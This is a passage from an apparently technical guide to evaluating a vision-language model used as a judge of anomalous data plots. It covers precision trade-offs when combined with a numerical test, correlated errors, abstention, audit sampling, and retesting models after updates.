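| Flagged by | Anomalous plots | Sound plots | Share that are anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 14.4 | 2.9 | 83% |
| Judge only | 1.6 | 55.9 | 3% |
| Numerical test only | 3.6 | 46.1 | 7% |
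| Neither | 0.4 | 875.1 | 0.05% |

Requiring both flags raises precision from 21% to 83% but lowers the hit rate from 80% to 72%. It would be sensible to stop the analysis when both tests flag a plot and have a person look when only one does. That would mean checking about 125 of 1,000 plots and missing less than half an anomaly on average. If that is too many plots to check, those flagged only by the judge can be dropped first, because they contain the fewest anomalies. The judge's stated confidence is usually a poor way to choose among them.

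The gain in precision depends heavily on the two tests not making the same errors. If their errors are independent, the numerical test will repeat only 5% of the judge's false alarms. The next table shows what happens if it repeats more of them, assuming the combined hit rate stays at 72%.

| Judge's false alarms that the numerical test repeats | Precision when both flag |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 83% |
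| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 83% (the most possible) | 23% |

In the worst case, the second test barely improves precision and still costs some hits.

The laboratory can check for shared mistakes by running both tests on the same null plots. If the tests' mistakes were independent, the numerical test would probably flag at most one of the 12 plots the judge wrongly flagged, with only about a 2% chance of flagging three or more. But even if it flagged none of them, it could still repeat 20% of the judge's false alarms in the long run, so this check needs many more null plots than the first one.

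### Choosing among the remedies

Running the numerical test first saves money because only about 67 of the 1,000 plots would then go to the judge. The final result would be the same as running both on every plot. But the sound plots that reach the judge would be those the numerical test flagged as unusual, so the judge's false-alarm rate on them may be well above 6%. The laboratory should measure this rate on null plots that the numerical test has flagged. It would have to generate about 4,000 null plots to get 200 flagged ones.

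A reference plot shows the judge what normal data look like, which is especially useful when the anomaly is hard to describe in numbers. A single null plot may be unusually smooth and make ordinary noise look suspicious, so several null plots show the normal range better. As with the ATLAS histograms, the reference needs to come from the same conditions as the new plot.

Letting the judge answer "cannot tell" can reduce false alarms, but it gives people more plots to check. Suppose the judge now flags 3% of null plots and 74% of planted anomalies, and answers "cannot tell" on 8% of null plots and 12% of planted anomalies. Precision rises from 21% to 33%. Out of 1,000 plots, the judge flags about 44 and can't decide on 81, so people have to check 125 instead of 75. They find about 17 of the 20 anomalies instead of 16. The three answers should be counted separately, because counting "cannot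 tell" as a pass would lower the reported false-alarm rate without showing the extra work.

Using several models as judges can help if they make different mistakes, but models from different companies may share expectations. All three models that Altman and Couch tested missed the falling diamond prices, so even a unanimous verdict would have been wrong.

Using software to compare the verdicts is safer than letting one model decide whether to accept another's. In another experiment, Altman and Couch had a second copy of each model, which could not see the conversation, describe the plot while ignoring the axis labels. These descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually questioned or ignored them.

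None of these remedies reveals a kind of anomaly that nobody thought to plant and every test misses. To find such anomalies, people have to review a random sample of plots that nothing has flagged. If the reviewers also get some flagged plots and don't know which are which, they can't assume that the unflagged ones are sound.

Such a sample is a poor way to measure the hit rate when anomalies are rare. With the original judge on its own, only about 4 of the 925 unflagged plots per 1,000 would be anomalous, so a reviewer who looked at 100 of them would have roughly a two in three chance of finding no anomalies. Even if the reviewer checked 300 and all were sound, by the rule of three up to 1% of unflagged plots could still be anomalous, and the hit rate could be as low as about 63%. The sample is much better for catching a large failure, such as a new detector fault that affects 5% of plots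 and that the judge always passes.

### Repeating the test

Results can go out of date quickly. Posit (2026) has also run an older test, bluffbench, on successive models. In its hardest condition, which uses secretly altered versions of well-known datasets, the best score rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A laboratory that rejected VLMs in 2025 because they reported the expected pattern instead of what the plot showed should test them again.

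The model that answers may not be the one the laboratory chose. Nearly all of Fable 5's failures on the altered datasets came after a safety filter classified the request as biology and passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the models Posit tested also did better inside Posit's own data-analysis assistant than in a minimal setup. The laboratory should record which model answered each request and repeat the test when the surrounding software changes.

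Testing the judge on the same plots before and after a change makes differences easier to detect. Suppose the judge flags 12 of 200 null plots before an update and 20 after it, with 10 plots newly flagged and 2 no longer flagged. The intervals for the two rates overlap, but an exact McNemar test on the 12 changed verdicts gives p = 0.04, which is fairly good evidence that the update has made false alarms more common.
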